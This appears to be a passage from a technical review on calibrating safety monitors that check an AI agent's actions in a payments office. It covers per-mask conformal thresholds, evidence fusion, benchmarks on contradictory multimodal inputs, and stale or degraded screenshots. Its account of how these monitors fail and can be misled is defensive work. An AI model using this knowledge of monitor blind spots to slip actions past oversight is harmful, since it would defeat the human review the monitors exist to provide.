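This always happens with MCCF's rule. Evidence can't be negative, so another channel can only increase the total S and lower u = K/S, whatever it shows. This is reasonable in a sense, because vacuity measures the amount of evidence, and two conflicting reports are more evidence than one. But it is misleading to read vacuity as overall uncertainty. MCCF also includes a network, left out of the example, that reads all the available channels together and adds its own evidence. Because this network reuses the same inputs, it can lower the vacuity further without any new information.

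The formula is a form of Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine uncertain evidence. Under this rule, the text gives a weight of 0.80 to "safe" and leaves 0.20 undecided, while the image gives 0.67 to "unsafe" and leaves 0.33 undecided. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.67 gives a weight of 0.53 for the impossible result that the payment is both safe and unsafe. The rule discards this weight and scales up the remaining 0.47 so that it sums to 1. The undecided part, 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.067, becomes 0.067/0.47 = 0.14.

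Researchers disagree about whether this is a good way to treat conflict. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) prefers Dempster's rule because it "strictly penalizes conflicting evidence". In the example, the contradiction does cut the probability of "safe" from 90% to 64%, but it doesn't raise the reported uncertainty above that of either channel. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which combines retrieved documents, warns that the rescaling can cause overconfidence under severe conflict, and offers a setting that moves the discarded weight to the undecided part. In the example, the undecided part would then be 0.067 + 0.53 = 0.60 instead of 0.14, which seems a much better signal for a monitor that has to decide whether to ask for help.

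Azizi uses disagreement more directly. A separate model predicts the target from each channel, and the interval widens as the standard deviation of these predictions grows. In the third of cases with the most disagreement, this raised coverage from 92.3% to 93.7%, while separate thresholds for low, medium and high disagreement raised it to 94.8%. But the standard deviation is always zero when only one channel is left, so a monitor that lost two of its three channels would appear to have perfect agreement. The monitor should therefore never compare disagreement across different masks.

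### A threshold for each presence mask

After combining the evidence, MCCF gives each possible label y the score

r = 1 − p_y + λu,

where λ is a constant chosen on separate data. It then applies split conformal prediction within each mask. If 100 calibration payments have the mask (1, 0, 1), the 91st smallest of their scores is the threshold for new payments without a recording. Other masks have their own thresholds.

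Moayedikia compared this with a single shared threshold on three datasets, using a 90% target. AVMNIST pairs pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones, CMU-MOSEI has seven levels of sentiment, and the task in UR-FUNNY is to decide whether a passage from a talk is humorous.

| Dataset | Thresholds | Coverage, complete inputs | Coverage, incomplete inputs | Average labels per set |
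|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST (10 labels) | One shared | 89.3% | 66.7% | 1.79 |
| | One per mask | 89.3% | 88.9% | 5.65 |
| CMU-MOSEI (7 labels) | One shared | 87.9% | 94.3% | 4.55 |
| | One per mask | 88.6% | 89.6% | 4.72 |
| UR-FUNNY (2 labels) | One shared | 90.2% | 95.1% | 1.83 |
| | One per mask | 90.7% | 90.1% | 1.72 |

On AVMNIST, the shared threshold produced prediction sets that left out the true digit for a third of the incomplete inputs. Moayedikia attributes this to averaging over different masks, but that can't fully explain it, because a threshold calibrated on the same mixture of masks as the test should include the true digit for about 90% of all inputs, and this one did so for 74.2%. It was apparently calibrated on complete inputs only. The comparison is still relevant because an operator could easily make the same mistake by calibrating a monitor on clean records. On the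 other two datasets, the shared threshold instead made the sets for incomplete inputs too cautious.

Separate thresholds fixed the coverage on AVMNIST, but the average prediction set grew from 1.79 to 5.65 of the ten digits. With only the audio, the model was close to guessing, and a model that guesses at random needs nine of the ten digits in its set to include the true one 90% of the time. The smaller sets were not a realistic alternative because they left out the true digit too often.

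The UR-FUNNY result is more relevant to a monitor with two verdicts. If none of the sets were empty, an average of 1.72 labels per set means that 72% of the sets contained both answers. The model was right only 57.6% of the time, so abstaining this often was justified. A payment monitor this weak would refer about 72 of every 100 payments to a person. Changing the thresholds wouldn't help, and the monitor would need better evidence or a better model.

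Coverage also varied across the 15 masks in a synthetic test with four channels, from 85.6% to 94.7%, with an average of 90.7%. Each mask had about 100 calibration cases and 33 test cases, so chance alone would produce a noticeable spread.

Vacuity depended more on which channel was missing than on how many were. On UR-FUNNY, it was 0.09 with text alone and 0.19 with sound and video but no text. This could help a monitor decide which input to fetch again, though Moayedikia notes that the link is only a correlation. With all three channels, vacuity was only 0.065 but the model was wrong 39% of the time, so vacuity can't be used as an error rate.

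The formula implies that the term λu in the score can produce a more decisive verdict when there is less evidence. For example, suppose two payments have the same mask and are both 65% likely to be safe, with λ at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.70. If the first has a vacuity of 0.05, the score for "unsafe" is 0.65 + 0.025 = 0.675, and the set contains both verdicts. If the second has less evidence, with a vacuity of 0.20, the score is 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75, and only "safe" remains. The average coverage still holds, but an operator should check for this effect or set λ to zero.

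### Unsafe actions need their own thresholds

Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are unsafe. A monitor that labels every action "safe" has 99% coverage, well above the target, but misses all 10 unsafe ones. Setting a separate threshold for each mask doesn't solve this, because the same monitor would have about 99% coverage within each mask.

The solution is to calibrate separately for each true label, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe for a medical classifier that must work for both healthy people and cancer patients. For each mask, the operator computes one threshold from past unsafe actions and another from past safe ones. A new action's set includes "unsafe" if the action's score for that verdict is within the unsafe threshold, and likewise for "safe". On average, at least 90% of unsafe actions then have "unsafe" in their set, so if the harness releases an action only when its set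 is exactly {safe}, the monitor misses at most 10% of unsafe actions.

This also exposes the useless monitor that gives every action a 99% chance of being safe. Every past unsafe action then has a score of 0.99, so the unsafe threshold is 0.99 and "unsafe" enters every set. The monitor meets its guarantee by sending all 1,000 actions to a person. The guarantee does not limit how often a safe action gets the set {safe, unsafe}, so the operator has to measure the resulting workload separately.

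The number of calibration cases needed grows quickly with the number of channels. There are 2^M − 1 masks with at least one of M channels present: 7 for three channels, 15 for four, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Moayedikia recommends about 100 cases per mask, which means 700 for three channels and 3,100 for five. Separate thresholds for two labels double these numbers. Unsafe cases are the hardest to collect. If 1% of payments are unsafe, the operator needs about 10,000 payments with a given mask to find 100 unsafe ones, and about 900 to find the minimum of nine.

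When some masks have too few cases, Moayedikia suggests grouping those that differ in few channels. This could be a bad choice in the payments office, where the masks (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) differ only in the recording, the one input that can confirm a new account. Zaffran and colleagues instead take complete cases and hide the channels that the new case lacks. One collection of 100 unsafe payments with all inputs could then serve all seven masks.

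Even with a separate threshold for each mask, the monitor may group cases that should be kept separate. Many payments without a recording go to familiar accounts, where the recording doesn't matter, but a few go to new ones, where it does. If only 5% involve a new account, the monitor could be wrong about all of them and still have 95% coverage for that mask. The operator should also divide the cases by whether the account has changed. Conformal prediction allows any such grouping, as long as the operator chooses it before looking at the calibration scores.

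The guarantee also covers only one action at a time, and an agent takes many. Azizi describes a standard correction that divides the permitted error rate by the number of predictions. For a 90% chance that all 20 sets in a run contain the true verdict, each set needs an error rate of 0.5%. That requires at least 199 calibration cases per group, and the sets will contain both verdicts more often.

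### When the guarantee stops holding

All of this depends on the mask correctly recording which inputs were delivered. If it marks a black screenshot as delivered, the harness applies the threshold for complete inputs, and the monitor treats the screenshot as evidence. The guarantee on the monitor's error rate does not cover this case.

The reason an input is missing also matters. Zaffran and colleagues' method of hiding channels assumes that inputs go missing completely at random, so that payments without recordings are otherwise like payments with them. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) calls this "a relatively strong assumption", although coverage also held in its simulations when absence depended on the data. A recorder that breaks down on random days satisfies the assumption, but one that fails mainly on foreign calls may not if payments abroad are also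 riskier. Like CURA's replayed runs, hiding channels in old records doesn't cover faults that change the agent's own behaviour.

Calibrating on real cases of absence is safer in this respect. It doesn't matter why the recordings are missing, as long as future payments without them resemble past ones. An attacker who cuts off a recording to hide a fraud would break that assumption. Moayedikia removed channels at random from both the calibration and test cases, so those experiments can't show how well calibrating on real absences works.

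Moayedikia shows that coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the total-variation distance between past and future cases with the same mask, meaning the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. With a 90% target (α = 0.1) and Δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. Operators rarely know Δ, but they can have people check a random sample of the monitor's verdicts for each mask, including payments it approved, and recalibrate when coverage drops.

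## What should a monitor conclude when its inputs contradict each other?

Separate thresholds for each presence mask don't help when all inputs arrive but two disagree, as with the payment shown as €8,400 on the screen and €4,800 in the log. A monitor that processes all its inputs together will usually return a single verdict. Its quality depends on whether the monitor detected the disagreement and, if it didn't, on which input it relied on. The evidence on both points comes from general-purpose models and sentiment classifiers, not from agent monitors.

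### How OMD-Bench creates contradictions

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (OMD-Bench), published in March 2026, uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, a car and a typewriter. Each one appears in a video, a sound recording and a written passage. People recognised the object from any one of these alone between 93% and 95% of the time. Each question asks for a fact about the object, such as which country developed the car, so a model must recognise the object and know the fact. It chooses between the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and an option to abstain.

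The researchers then replaced some of the channels with material about other objects, chosen at random. Three channels allow eight patterns of replacement, from none to all three. With 255 questions and two collections, one with real and one with AI-generated video and sound, this makes 4,080 cases. The table shows how often people and five of the ten tested models abstained on the AI-generated collection. Results on the real collection were similar.

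| | No channel replaced | One | Two | All three | All three, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 81.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.9% | 14.5% | 31.4% | 70.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 2.0% | 6.1% | 22.6% | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 59.6% | 56.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 14.9% | 12.7% |

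When all three channels were replaced, none of the ten models abstained in more than 82% of cases. VideoLLaMA2 nearly always chose an answer, even though nothing in its input was about the object in question.

The models' confidence was a poor indicator of error. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% when all channels agreed to 60.0% when all three had been replaced, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen answer fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%. An operator who sent only verdicts below 90% confidence for human review would catch few of these errors.

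When all three channels were replaced, asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average abstention rate from 52% to 45%. Gemini 2.0's rate fell most, from 81% to 51%. Reasoning also raised confidence to about 98% or more at every level of conflict for six of the eight models that reveal word probabilities. Without reasoning, Qwen3-Omni Instruct's confidence fell from 95% to 81% as conflict increased, but with reasoning it stayed at 100%. Confidence probably rises because the model has already written its conclusion before answering, so the final word only repeats it. The probability of that word then indicates very little about whether the conclusion is right.

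### Is it a mistake to abstain when two of three channels are wrong?

OMD-Bench usually counts abstention as an error when two channels have been replaced, on the grounds that the one intact channel is enough to answer the question. But it is unclear how an observer could know which channel is intact.

Suppose the video shows a typewriter, the sound is of a horse and the text is about rain. These inputs could come from a typewriter question with the sound and text replaced, a horse question with the video and text replaced, or a rain question with the video and sound replaced. Each question has a different correct answer, so the inputs alone do not meet Ferrando's condition for a sufficient view. Yet the human annotators abstained on fewer than 2% of such cases on average, and on no more than 3.9% for any pair of replaced inputs.

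The answer options probably revealed which channel was intact. The annotators identified the object in each channel, looked up which option it supported, and chose the option with the most support. If the list contains the typewriter's answer but not the horse's or the rain's, the typewriter's answer wins by one vote to none. This explanation is an inference from the labelling rule, and it is incomplete. If the wrong options belonged to three random objects out of the other 26, at least one replacement would match a wrong option in about 22% of cases, and most of those would be ties that call for abstention. The researchers presumably chose the options in some other way.

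A further test, in which the researchers removed the options for two Qwen3-Omni models, fits this explanation. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 66% with clean inputs, and from about 66% to 6% with two channels replaced. The larger drop came when the channels no longer contained a majority. The models had other difficulties too, since picking one of the three channels at random should have scored around 22%.

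A payment monitor isn't given a list of options that reveals which input to trust. If the screenshot, the call and the log show three different accounts, the monitor should pass the case to a person, though this would usually count as a failure on the benchmark.

This choice affects the models' ranking. The benchmark's main measure of abstention is the average gap between a model's abstention rate and the human rate across the four levels of replacement. Gemini 2.5 has the smallest gap, 15.8 points, and Gemini 2.0 comes fifth with 21.1. If the target for two replaced channels were 100% instead of the human rate of 1.2%, Gemini 2.0 would have the smallest gap, 24.5 points, and Gemini 2.5 would come fifth with 31.2, based on the published rates.

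The stricter target also changes the assessment of step-by-step reasoning. By the benchmark's measure, reasoning improved abstention for eight of ten models and cut Gemini 2.0's gap to 19.5. Under the stricter target, reasoning would widen Gemini 2.0's gap from 24.5 to 32.8. The model improved on the benchmark's measure mostly by abstaining less often when two channels were wrong.

The benchmark's scoring makes more sense when only one channel has been replaced, because the other two agree and the replacements are random. Majority voting is riskier in the payments office, because the amounts on the screen and in the log may both come from the same scanned invoice, which would make them a single source.

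### Do models favour text?

OMD-Bench suggests that models rely more on text than on video or sound. Averaged over the ten models, replacing the written passage lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 70.5%, while replacing the video lowered it to 83.9% and replacing the sound to 89.3%. When the sound was the only intact channel, the models were right 36.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the passages may have been richer than the recordings, although people recognised the objects equally well from both.

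Models can favor text over audio even when the prompt tells them not to. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) built 57,602 conflicts in eight languages by changing one detail in the transcript of a recorded sentence, for example from "three cats" to "five cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the transcript in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2%, and two smaller open models in 48.8% and 63.2%. Gemini's rate was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese.

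Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, so an inability to understand the recordings doesn't explain why it followed the false text. When Billa gave the models a separate speech recogniser's transcript of each recording beside the false one, Gemini followed the false text in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. These rates leave out 3,855 cases in which the recogniser got the key detail wrong, but even if the models had followed the false text in all of them, the rates would be about 8%.

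In other conflicts, models show the opposite preference. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 8,000 cases in which a picture, a sound and a sentence each indicated something different, such as three different animals. The picture was either a photograph or an image of a written statement, and the sound was either a real recording or a spoken statement. These options gave four combinations per model, and the image was the most common single influence in 18 of the 20 settings. Gemma 4 E4B relied on the audio in 0.9% of cases with a photograph and a real recording, but in 25.4% when a spoken statement replaced the recording.

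Piao and colleagues consider a response right if it points out the conflict or reports all three inputs without choosing between them, because nothing in their cases makes one channel more reliable than another. This is a better standard for a monitor than the scoring in OMD-Bench. Few models met it, even when all three inputs were statements, which made such responses most likely. In that condition, Qwen2.5-Omni met the standard 60.1% of the time, while the other four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, met it between 1.5% and 13.6% of the time.

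### Relative uncertainty, and the order of the inputs

Perhaps a model follows whichever channel it finds easier to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this with pictures of coloured shapes and sentences that gave a different colour. They made the pictures harder with clutter and partly hidden shapes, and the sentences harder with indirect wording, such as "the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings". Six open models answered from each channel alone, and the researchers measured the entropy H of the answer, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one word and grows as the probability spreads out. The relative uncertainty of the text is

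ΔH = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image).

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, ΔH is −1, so the text is the easier channel. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as ΔH rose. They differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which they followed each channel half the time. The balance point was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly easier before they followed it as often as the image. For the LLaVA models, it was near or above zero.

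In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed how steep this effect can be by asking Qwen3-VL-8B about images paired with contradictory text. With sharp images, the model's answer matched the image 47% of the time and the text 42% of the time. With the heaviest blur, it matched the image only 3% of the time and the text 85% of the time. Yet the model still answered 65% of the questions correctly when given only the blurred images. A monitor that could read €8,400 in a slightly blurred screenshot might therefore ignore that figure once it also received the log.

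Relative uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the order of the inputs matters too. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, a study from September 2026, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions. The models received two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as text and the other as a picture of text. This is fairly close to comparing a log with a screenshot. The researchers scored each model's preference as

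G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate),

where each rate is the share of questions on which the model consistently gave that passage's answer.

Swapping the order of the two passages reversed the preferred channel for eight of the 13 models on one dataset and six on the other. InternVL3-8B mostly adopted whichever passage came last. About 97% of its consistent answers followed the text when the image came first (a score of −93), and about 79% followed the image when the text came first (+59). Swapping the order changes neither a model's uncertainty about each passage by itself nor a fixed inherent preference, so the account of Zhang and colleagues needs at least one more factor.

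Lee and colleagues conclude that a model's preference for text or images is largely arbitrary, which is true of most models they tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image on both datasets and in both orders, by 4 to 85 points, and the two LLaVA models always favoured the text. The studies don't directly refute one another, because they used different material, from long passages to single sentences. A published preference for text or images is therefore a poor guide to what a particular monitor will do. An operator can test a monitor by creating contradictions in old payment records, presenting the inputs in both orders and counting how often the monitor follows each.

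### When the right answer is there but the text wins

In *Words Speak Louder?* (November 2026), Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model to judge from words, voice and face whether a speaker's feelings were positive or negative. They tested it on four collections of video clips. When the channels agreed, the model was right on 90–98% of clips. It was right on only 17–59% of conflict cases, where the words clearly suggested the wrong answer and the voice or face clearly suggested the right one, as when someone says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". The same model without the text was right on 63–87% of these cases.

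So the model could often answer correctly from the voice and face alone, but answered incorrectly when it also received the words. The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers chose the clips. In every conflict case the text is misleading by definition, so removing it is bound to help. The result therefore doesn't imply that a monitor should ignore its log.

Wang and colleagues assembled 620 clips with misleading words and 280 with a misleading face or gesture, drawn from seven sources and all confirmed by people. Existing multimodal models solved at most 32.7% of the clips with misleading words. Reversing the answers of a text-only model solved 94.4% of those clips, but only 0.7% of the other 280. A monitor can therefore score well on one kind of conflict by automatically distrusting one channel, so an operator should test it both on payments where the log is wrong and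 on payments where the screenshot is wrong.

The researchers also compared ways of detecting a conflict. Comparing the model's internal states with all inputs to those with text alone worked hardly better than chance on three of the four collections (AUROC 0.53–0.60). Comparing the answers the model gave from each channel separately worked much better (AUROC up to 0.92).

Such comparisons still produce false alarms. In one collection of clips, the video-only and text-only answers differed on 73% of clips where the channels conflicted and 27% of clips where they agreed. If 100 of 1,000 clips were conflicts, this test would flag 73 of them and 243 of the other 900, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. Comparing payment amounts should be more reliable than comparing feelings, because two amounts either match or they don't, but a misread digit would still look like a contradiction.

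### Making a chosen channel prevail

If an operator knows which channel to trust, the simplest method is to say so in the prompt. In Billa's tests on English and Japanese, Gemini followed the false transcript in 19.0% of cases with the standard warning, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. An operator can't honestly say the log was deliberately corrupted if it might be correct.

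Telling Gemini to transcribe the audio before answering made the problem worse, raising the rate to 33.0%, even though transcription by a separate program had nearly solved it. This may be because Gemini had access to the false text as it transcribed, while the separate program never received it. Billa suggests instead that writing a transcript reinforces the model's reliance on text. Either way, processing the recording in a separate step seems safer than asking the model to process it carefully within one large prompt.

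Asking a model to balance text and images is also unreliable. When Lee and colleagues told two models to consider both jointly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B moved closer to neutral, but GPT-5.4's score went from 2 to 71 in favour of the image when the image came first. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting inputs lowered its score from 74 to 52 when the text came first, but only moved it from −69 to −67 when the image came first.

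Pan and colleagues adjust the model's attention heads, small components that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. To choose which heads to adjust, they ran the model on a conflicting image and text, on the image alone and on the text alone. They then copied one head's output at a time from a single-channel run into the conflicting run and measured how far the answer shifted. Using ten examples, they found the 30 heads out of more than 1,000 that shifted it most. During use, their method makes these heads attend more to the trusted channel and less to the other.

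The table shows how often four models gave the answer supported by the image on one benchmark where images and text contradict each other. The last column gives their rates for the same images without text.

| Model | No intervention | Told to follow the image | Attention heads adjusted | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3% | 61.1% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 48.8% | 59.8% | 84.4% |
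| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5% | 38.8% | 61.0% | 86.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Adjusting the heads clearly works better than prompting, but deleting the text works even better for all four models. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using only the trusted channel may be a strong alternative when the operator knows which channel to trust. Keeping both channels is useful when they agree, since accuracy then rises to 94–96%. A variant of the method therefore compares the image-only and text-only answers and intervenes strongly only when they differ. Adjusting the heads also requires access to the model's internals, which operators who use a commercial model through an API don't have.

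Another method tries to reduce the influence of the dominant channel without deciding which channel to trust in each case. Piao and colleagues adjusted Gemma 4's next-word probabilities to favour what it would write from the audio alone. In the setting where all inputs were statements, this raised the share of answers that acknowledged the conflict or withheld a choice from 7.2% to 38.6%. Text influence increased somewhat in all four settings, and even in the best setting, more than half of the answers still didn't acknowledge the conflict.

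Wang and colleagues let the voice or face overrule the combined answer whenever it confidently disagreed with the words. In one collection, this raised accuracy on conflict cases from 58.6% to 72.3%, but lowered it from 93.7% to 86.8% on clips where the channels agreed. At those rates, the override helps overall only if conflicts make up at least a third of the two groups combined. They also trained a version of the model to judge each channel separately, and withheld training on the combined answer when those judgments disagreed. On the 620 clips with misleading words, this raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.7%, slightly below the 61.9% that answering "negative" every time would have scored.

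These methods either make a model rely on a channel someone has already chosen or weaken its default preference for one channel. None of them can determine which channel is right. If a company sets its monitor to rely on the screen and the screen is wrong, better control only makes the monitor follow the error more consistently.

### A procedure for the disputed payment

The most useful idea in these studies is to get an answer from each channel before combining anything. None of them tried this with an agent monitor, but it would be easy to build for the payments office. In the disputed payment, for example, the form on the screen might also contain the new account number, and the supplier might read out the same number in the call.

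1. **Read each channel separately.** The harness sends the screenshot and the recording in separate requests and asks the model only to copy out what each one contains. As in the safeguard against invented screenshots, the expected values stay out of the prompt. An ordinary program reads the log, and "cannot read" is always an acceptable answer.

2. **Compare the facts one by one.** The amounts contradict each other. The account numbers from the screen and the call match. Both differ from the account on file, as they should when a supplier changes banks. The comparison program therefore needs the company's rules as well as a test for equality.

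3. **Check for a reading error.** If the model reads the amount, the account on the screen and the account in the call correctly 98% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it will misread at least one of them in about 6% of payments. A new, closer screenshot of the amount would remove many of these false contradictions. Asking again about the same picture might only repeat the mistake.

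4. **Report the disagreement as it is.** If the amounts still differ, the monitor's verdict should read something like "Amount unresolved: screen €8,400, approved order €4,800. Account: screen and call agree." The harness should reject any approval while a required fact is unresolved.

Averaging the monitor's confidence in each payment detail would hide which detail is in doubt. If the monitor were 95% sure that the account was right and 5% sure that the amount was, the average would be 50%, which could also describe a payment where a mumbled phone call and a blurred screenshot left it unsure of both. The rule for combining evidence in the last section had a similar defect, because a contradiction could lower the uncertainty it reported. A reviewer who sees both amounts can open the original order and find out whether the agent typed the wrong figure or the log contains an old version of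 the order.

The company can also decide in advance which source to trust for each fact. For example, it might take the amount from the signed order and confirm the account by calling the number on file. It should base these rules on where the records come from, not on which channel a model tends to follow.

Reading each channel separately takes extra requests and can miss a problem that appears only when the channels are combined, such as a supplier who sounds surprised by an invoice that looks normal. The operator can also keep a combined reading that is allowed to raise an alarm but not to override a disagreement between the separate readings. Even when the channels agree, they may be forged.

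## How can a degraded or out-of-date input be detected?

The procedure for the disputed payment assumes that the screenshot accurately shows the screen at the moment of the click. Often no part of the system checks this. Most of the evidence on how this assumption fails comes from agents that operate screens, and the rest comes from a simulated drone system and cars. None of it comes from tests of a monitor's own inputs.

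### Screen evidence that doesn't match the screen

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 335 failures in 40 open-source agents to the tools that connect the model to the screen. In 88 of these failures (26.3%), the tools gave the agent screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or tied to the wrong target.

In one case, the agent UI-TARS-desktop was sending a WhatsApp message. While it works, it shrinks its own window to a small transparent panel that stays on top of the desktop. The agent typed the message correctly and then clicked where the screenshot showed the "Send" button. The panel lay over that spot, so the operating system delivered the click to the panel and the message never went out. The screenshot was accurate, but it couldn't show which window would receive a click at that point.

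Some of these faults are easy to notice. AppAgent, a phone agent, tried to tap item 70 on a screen with 66 detected items, which caused an error. Others are silent. For example, a tool in Clevrr-Computer always reports a display of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did something wrong and no error stopped it.

Shao and colleagues put early success messages in a separate category, outside the 88. For example, the agent cua reports that a key press succeeded before the operating system finishes redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot still shows the old page. The effect on a monitor is the same as that of any other stale screenshot.

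Taking a screenshot can also change what is on the screen. In the agent computer_use_ootb, each screenshot closed the menu that the agent had just opened, so the agent kept reopening it indefinitely. An operator who wants the monitor to take extra screenshots should first test whether the extra screenshots disturb the agent.

The 26.3% is a share of the defects the study catalogued, not of the failures users encounter. Shao and colleagues confirmed 99 failures from bug reports, then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and counted each one they could reproduce.

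### Ordinary clutter and delays

Everyday disturbances can mislead an agent even when its tools work. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) identified seven common ones in 5,318 recorded user sessions, including slow pages and lost connections. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 42 kinds of disturbance affected agents on 207 web and phone tasks. Seven agents had three attempts at each task, with and without the disturbance, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8.

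Every agent lost between 13.8% and 78.6% of its clean score. The table gives the losses from visual disturbances alone. The losses are relative, so a 41.4% loss would reduce a score of 50% to 29.3%.

| Agent | What it receives | Loss under visual noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshots | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshots | 10.1% |
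| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshots, with recognised text and icons | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshots and element text | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshots and page structure | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshots and a list of elements | 62.5% |

Browser-Use still lost 41.4% with both page structure and screenshots, although a second channel should in principle make an agent sturdier. Wu and colleagues suggest that page structure helps only while it matches what is on the screen and what a click will hit. For instance, a button covered by a banner may still be in the page structure. The agents differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. The AppAgent figure also rests on few tasks, since AppAgent solved only 14 of its 35 tasks without any disturbance.

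"Visual noise" here mostly means changes to the page itself, such as cookie banners, video advertisements or tiny text. The screenshot accurately shows the cluttered page, so an image-quality check would find nothing wrong with it. Averaged over the agents, visual noise did the least harm (16.0%), and timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, did the most (35.3%).

Disturbances also changed the runs that succeeded. When an agent solved a task both with and without the disturbance, the number of edits needed to turn one run into the other was 81% of the number of steps in the clean run. A monitor like CURA, which sets its threshold using ordinary successful runs, might raise more false alarms on a cluttered page, though nobody has tested this.

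*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine common disturbances to OSWorld tasks. The best existing model tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 24.21% of the clean tasks and an average of 18.13% across the nine disturbances. (The published average of 18.74% includes the clean run.) Pop-ups, a changed screen resolution and login checks caused nearly three quarters of the loss. Marks and subtitles on the screen each lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

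The agents tended to proceed as if the starting environment were normal. They carried on with the task when there was no network connection, or tried to get past a login page without the password. Sun and colleagues therefore added an "onlooker", a second model that compares the starting screen with a list of known errors. It also describes each change on the screen during the run, so that the agent doesn't treat an outside event as the result of its own action.

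With the onlooker and extra training, the average score across the nine disturbances rose to 22.34%. The score with login checks nearly doubled, from 10.48% to 20.15%, but the score with a changed resolution rose only from 11.69% to 12.53%. The training used tasks from the same benchmark and also raised the score on clean tasks, so these results don't isolate the onlooker's contribution. The models are also weak by current standards. The agent in the CURA test solved 80% of its OSWorld tasks, and its losses from these disturbances might be quite different.

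### What happens between two screenshots

A typical screen-operating agent takes one screenshot per step, every three to five seconds, and receives no sound. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that the agent misses anything that appears and disappears between screenshots. If an accounting program shows the warning "Another user changed these bank details" for two seconds and screenshots are four seconds apart, the warning will appear in a screenshot only about half the time. A monitor that receives the agent's screenshots has the same gaps.

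Li and Shi propose an observation interface that records continuously while the agent still acts one step at a time. It adds three things to the usual screenshot:

- *Extra pictures.* The software samples the screen about three times a second and keeps a picture if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept, up to five per step.
- *Speech.* If the sound is loud enough, a speech recogniser transcribes it. Each clip overlaps the previous one by about 3.5 seconds, because a step often ends in the middle of a sentence.
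- *Written notes.* With each action, the model describes what is new on the screen. The notes stay in its record after the software has removed the old pictures.

In one task, a web page rotated through five customer reviews, and the agent had to count those containing the word "excellent". Each screenshot could show only one review, but the agent used its notes to find the answer in three steps.

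On 100 tasks with moving or spoken content, the interface raised success rates from 38% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 21% to 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 37% to 57% for GPT-5.4. Better observation explains only part of the improvement. For Claude, 19 of the 44 percentage points came from a more structured prompt that listed the page's elements, before the software added any pictures or sound.

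More input didn't always help. With the extra input, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 36% to 45%, which was not a statistically significant gain, and it reached 57% when the researchers removed the extra pictures. Agents generally did worse at browser games because the added work slowed them down.

A payment monitor could use the same interface, but the 1% rule would need changing. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, 1% is about 20,700 pixels. A 22-character account number, with each character 10 pixels wide and 18 high, covers about 4,000 pixels, so changing it wouldn't trigger an extra picture. The operator could apply the rule only to the part of the form that holds the payment details. The volume test has a similar weakness, because a broken recorder and a quiet phone line both produce silence.

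### Five checks and their gaps

Nobody seems to have compared the available checks on the same set of faults. The entries below follow from how each check works.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamp | An old screenshot that arrives late | A page that changed just after the capture |
| Sequence number | Lost, repeated or reordered pieces | A frozen picture that keeps getting new numbers |
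| Comparison with the live window | A covered button or a list that has moved | False content in the right window |
| Image-quality score | Blur, black frames, heavy compression | A sharp picture of the wrong thing or the wrong moment |
| Learned fault detector | Faults like those in its training data | Unfamiliar faults, and faulty inputs that look normal |

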